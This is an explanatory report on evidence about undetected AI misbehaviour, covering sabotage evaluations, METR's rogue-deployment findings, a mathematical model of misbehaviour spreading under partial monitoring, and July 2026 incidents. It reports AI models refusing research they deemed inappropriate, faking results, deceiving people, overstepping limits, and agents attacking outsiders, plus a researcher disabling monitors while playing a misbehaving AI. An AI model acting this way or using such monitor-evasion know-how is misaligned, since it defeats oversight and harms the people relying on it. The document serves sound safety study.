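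Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for deliberate sabotage by putting four models in simulations of an AI company. Each model worked as a research assistant and had to monitor, change or improve an AI model, and in some versions the model it had to change was itself. They found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged some cases, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. Two Anthropic models often refused to help with research they considered inappropriate, but an open refusal is easy for a supervisor to notice.

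The result is reassuring about these four models, the newest of which was an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, but it is weaker evidence about later ones. Some models also suspected that they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this possibility without being asked in 26.5% of cases, and in 36.3% when it could reason first. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might commit sabotage only when it was highly confident of escaping detection, which their simulations could miss.

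METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report, published in May after METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

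This limit on severity depends on somebody starting the investigation. To test the monitoring that might prompt one, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes. Monitors can read the reasoning of current models, so METR thinks these models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. This protection would weaken if later models reasoned in a form people couldn't read.

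METR also found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. These findings suggest a typical undetected act today is a faked result. A faked safety test result could still do lasting harm.

Developers have published figures on how often their models misbehave, but these are of little use for judging how severe the consequences could be. EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, cites deception rates in OpenAI's ordinary traffic of about 4.8% for an older model, o3, and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. It also cites tests by Google DeepMind in which Gemini models sabotaged 2% to 3% of simulated coding and research tasks, and far fewer when the scenarios were more natural. EleutherAI used these figures to study what could happen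 if misbehaviour carried forward from one generation of AI to the next.

### How misbehaviour could grow under partial detection

EleutherAI's mathematical model divides the work that AI does in developing new AI into two kinds. Cooperative work helps people to oversee and correct later systems. Uncooperative work is work that a thorough later audit would flag as misbehaviour, and that tends to make later systems uncooperative too. These are the main quantities, with EleutherAI's central estimates for today:

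| Quantity | Meaning | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share | Share of the AI's development work that is uncooperative | 5% |
| Leakage | Share of well-intentioned work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI | 6.2% |
| Self-propagation | How well uncooperative work reproduces itself, compared with cooperative work | Equally well |
| Observed fraction | Share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers | 50% |
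| Fixed fraction | Share of misbehaviour that developers have also fixed | 28% |
| Evasion advantage | Effect of uncooperative work on evading monitors, compared with cooperative work on improving them | 2 to 1 |

Nobody can measure the uncooperative share directly. EleutherAI estimates it by dividing the rate that developers observe by the fraction they are able to observe:

true share = observed rate ÷ observed fraction = 2.5% ÷ 0.5 = 5%

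If monitoring really covers 90% of misbehaviour, the true share is only 2.8%. If it covers 30%, the share is 8.3%.

New uncooperative work comes from leakage and from existing uncooperative work that reproduces itself, minus whatever the fixes stop:

new uncooperative work = (leakage + self-propagation) × (1 − fixed fraction)

In the model, there are currently about 500 units of human work for every 100 units of AI work. If 5 of those AI units are uncooperative, the 595 well-intentioned units accidentally produce about 37 uncooperative ones, and the existing 5 reproduce themselves, making 42. Fixes stop 28% of these, leaving about 30, which is 5% of all the new work, so the uncooperative share stays the same.

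Now suppose AI does nearly all the development, so human work is negligible. The 95 cooperative units leak about 6 uncooperative units, and the other 5 reproduce themselves, making 11. Fixes stop 3 and leave 8, or about 8% of the new work. The share rises even though leakage and fixes are unchanged, because uncooperative work is now a larger part of the total that reproduces itself.

As the share of uncooperative AI rises, it also works harder to evade the monitors, so developers observe and fix a smaller fraction of its misbehaviour. On the central estimates, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. By its equations, monitoring would then cover only about a third of the misbehaviour, so developers would observe a rate of roughly 8%. That observed rate would be a little over three times today's, while the true share would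 be five times today's.

To test how informative the observed rate is, EleutherAI ran the model many times with different plausible values. In 35% of runs the model ended well, meaning that the uncooperative share stayed below 10%. Of the runs in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI work matched human work, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the runs in which it was higher. A higher observed rate is therefore a useful warning. But for every run that ended well, there was another that ended badly, and the two observed rates never differed by more than two percentage points. EleutherAI concludes that a clean record is never proof of safety.

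A sudden change would be easier to notice than a slow rise. If a new generation of AI abruptly became uncooperative, it would need time to develop ways of evading the monitors, and the observed rate of wrongdoing would jump in the meantime.

EleutherAI acknowledges that these results depend heavily on guesses. It treats all of today's misbehaviour as self-reproducing, which it says is not true now but may become more so. If only a tenth of it reproduces itself, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5% instead of 25%. Halving the leakage or roughly tripling the monitoring would also keep the share below 10%. Faster repair alone could never bring it below about 8%, because developers can fix only what they have observed.

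The model predicts that if earlier audits missed some misbehaviour, newer audits will find more of it in the same AI models. Anthropic tended to find more when it retested older AI models, which gives this prediction some support. But the newer audits also used different AI judges, which may have been stricter. The model also doesn't estimate damage. A 25% share could consist mostly of padded results or include an act that ruins a company, so it is better evidence for investing in monitoring than for any particular forecast of disaster.

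### Two readings of July 2026

The incidents at OpenAI and AISI in July 2026 are now the main real-world evidence in the debate over how severe undetected wrongdoing could become. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe loss of control as when an AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Some researchers see the incidents as a large step toward loss of control. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents attacked outsiders before their supervisors understood what was happening, two months after METR's forecast about rogue deployments.

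*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) presents the AISI incident as part of "a growing problem of control". *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes the OpenAI agents as rogue and reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

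Sceptics blame the people who built the tests. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* covers the OpenAI case and a similar one at Anthropic, where a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator left three models with internet access. Both companies had deliberately relaxed the safeguards, and the models were trying to complete the tests they were given. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, called the incidents "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". The harm was also limited, and people regained control within days.

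The sceptics have the better explanation of what went wrong in July. Cutting off internet access or monitoring the agents live would have prevented most of the damage. The agents were pursuing test scores and apparently did not seek lasting power. But the sceptics' conclusion that the danger is modest also requires that developers keep such faults out of future tests, and that whatever kept the harm small in July will still apply to more capable agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI are among the organisations best equipped to avoid such faults, yet all three had them within a few months, so preventable faults can still keep happening.

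The more alarming interpretation depends on agents behaving this way with ordinary safeguards in place, and on their becoming better at hiding and harder to stop. There is little evidence for the first, since AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The agents at OpenAI stopped when staff ended their runs. The events of July therefore showed that agents can break rules together on a large scale, but not that they can keep going once people try to stop them.

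People might also lose control of an agent that never escapes. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that breaks out and gathers resources for itself, but gives more immediate priority to one that an institution deploys legitimately and that gradually exceeds its intended role. As agents prove useful, people review them less critically and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. The paper treats the Kiro outage as an example of what can go wrong after deployment, though a 13-hour outage is far less serious than a loss of control. As of June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of either kind of loss of control.

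Repeating the July tests with normal safeguards and full monitoring would help settle the disagreement. If agents still tried to get out, or resisted an attempt to stop them, the sceptics' explanation would look inadequate. If they stopped trying, and new audits of their logs found nothing hidden, the alarmed reading would be much less convincing.
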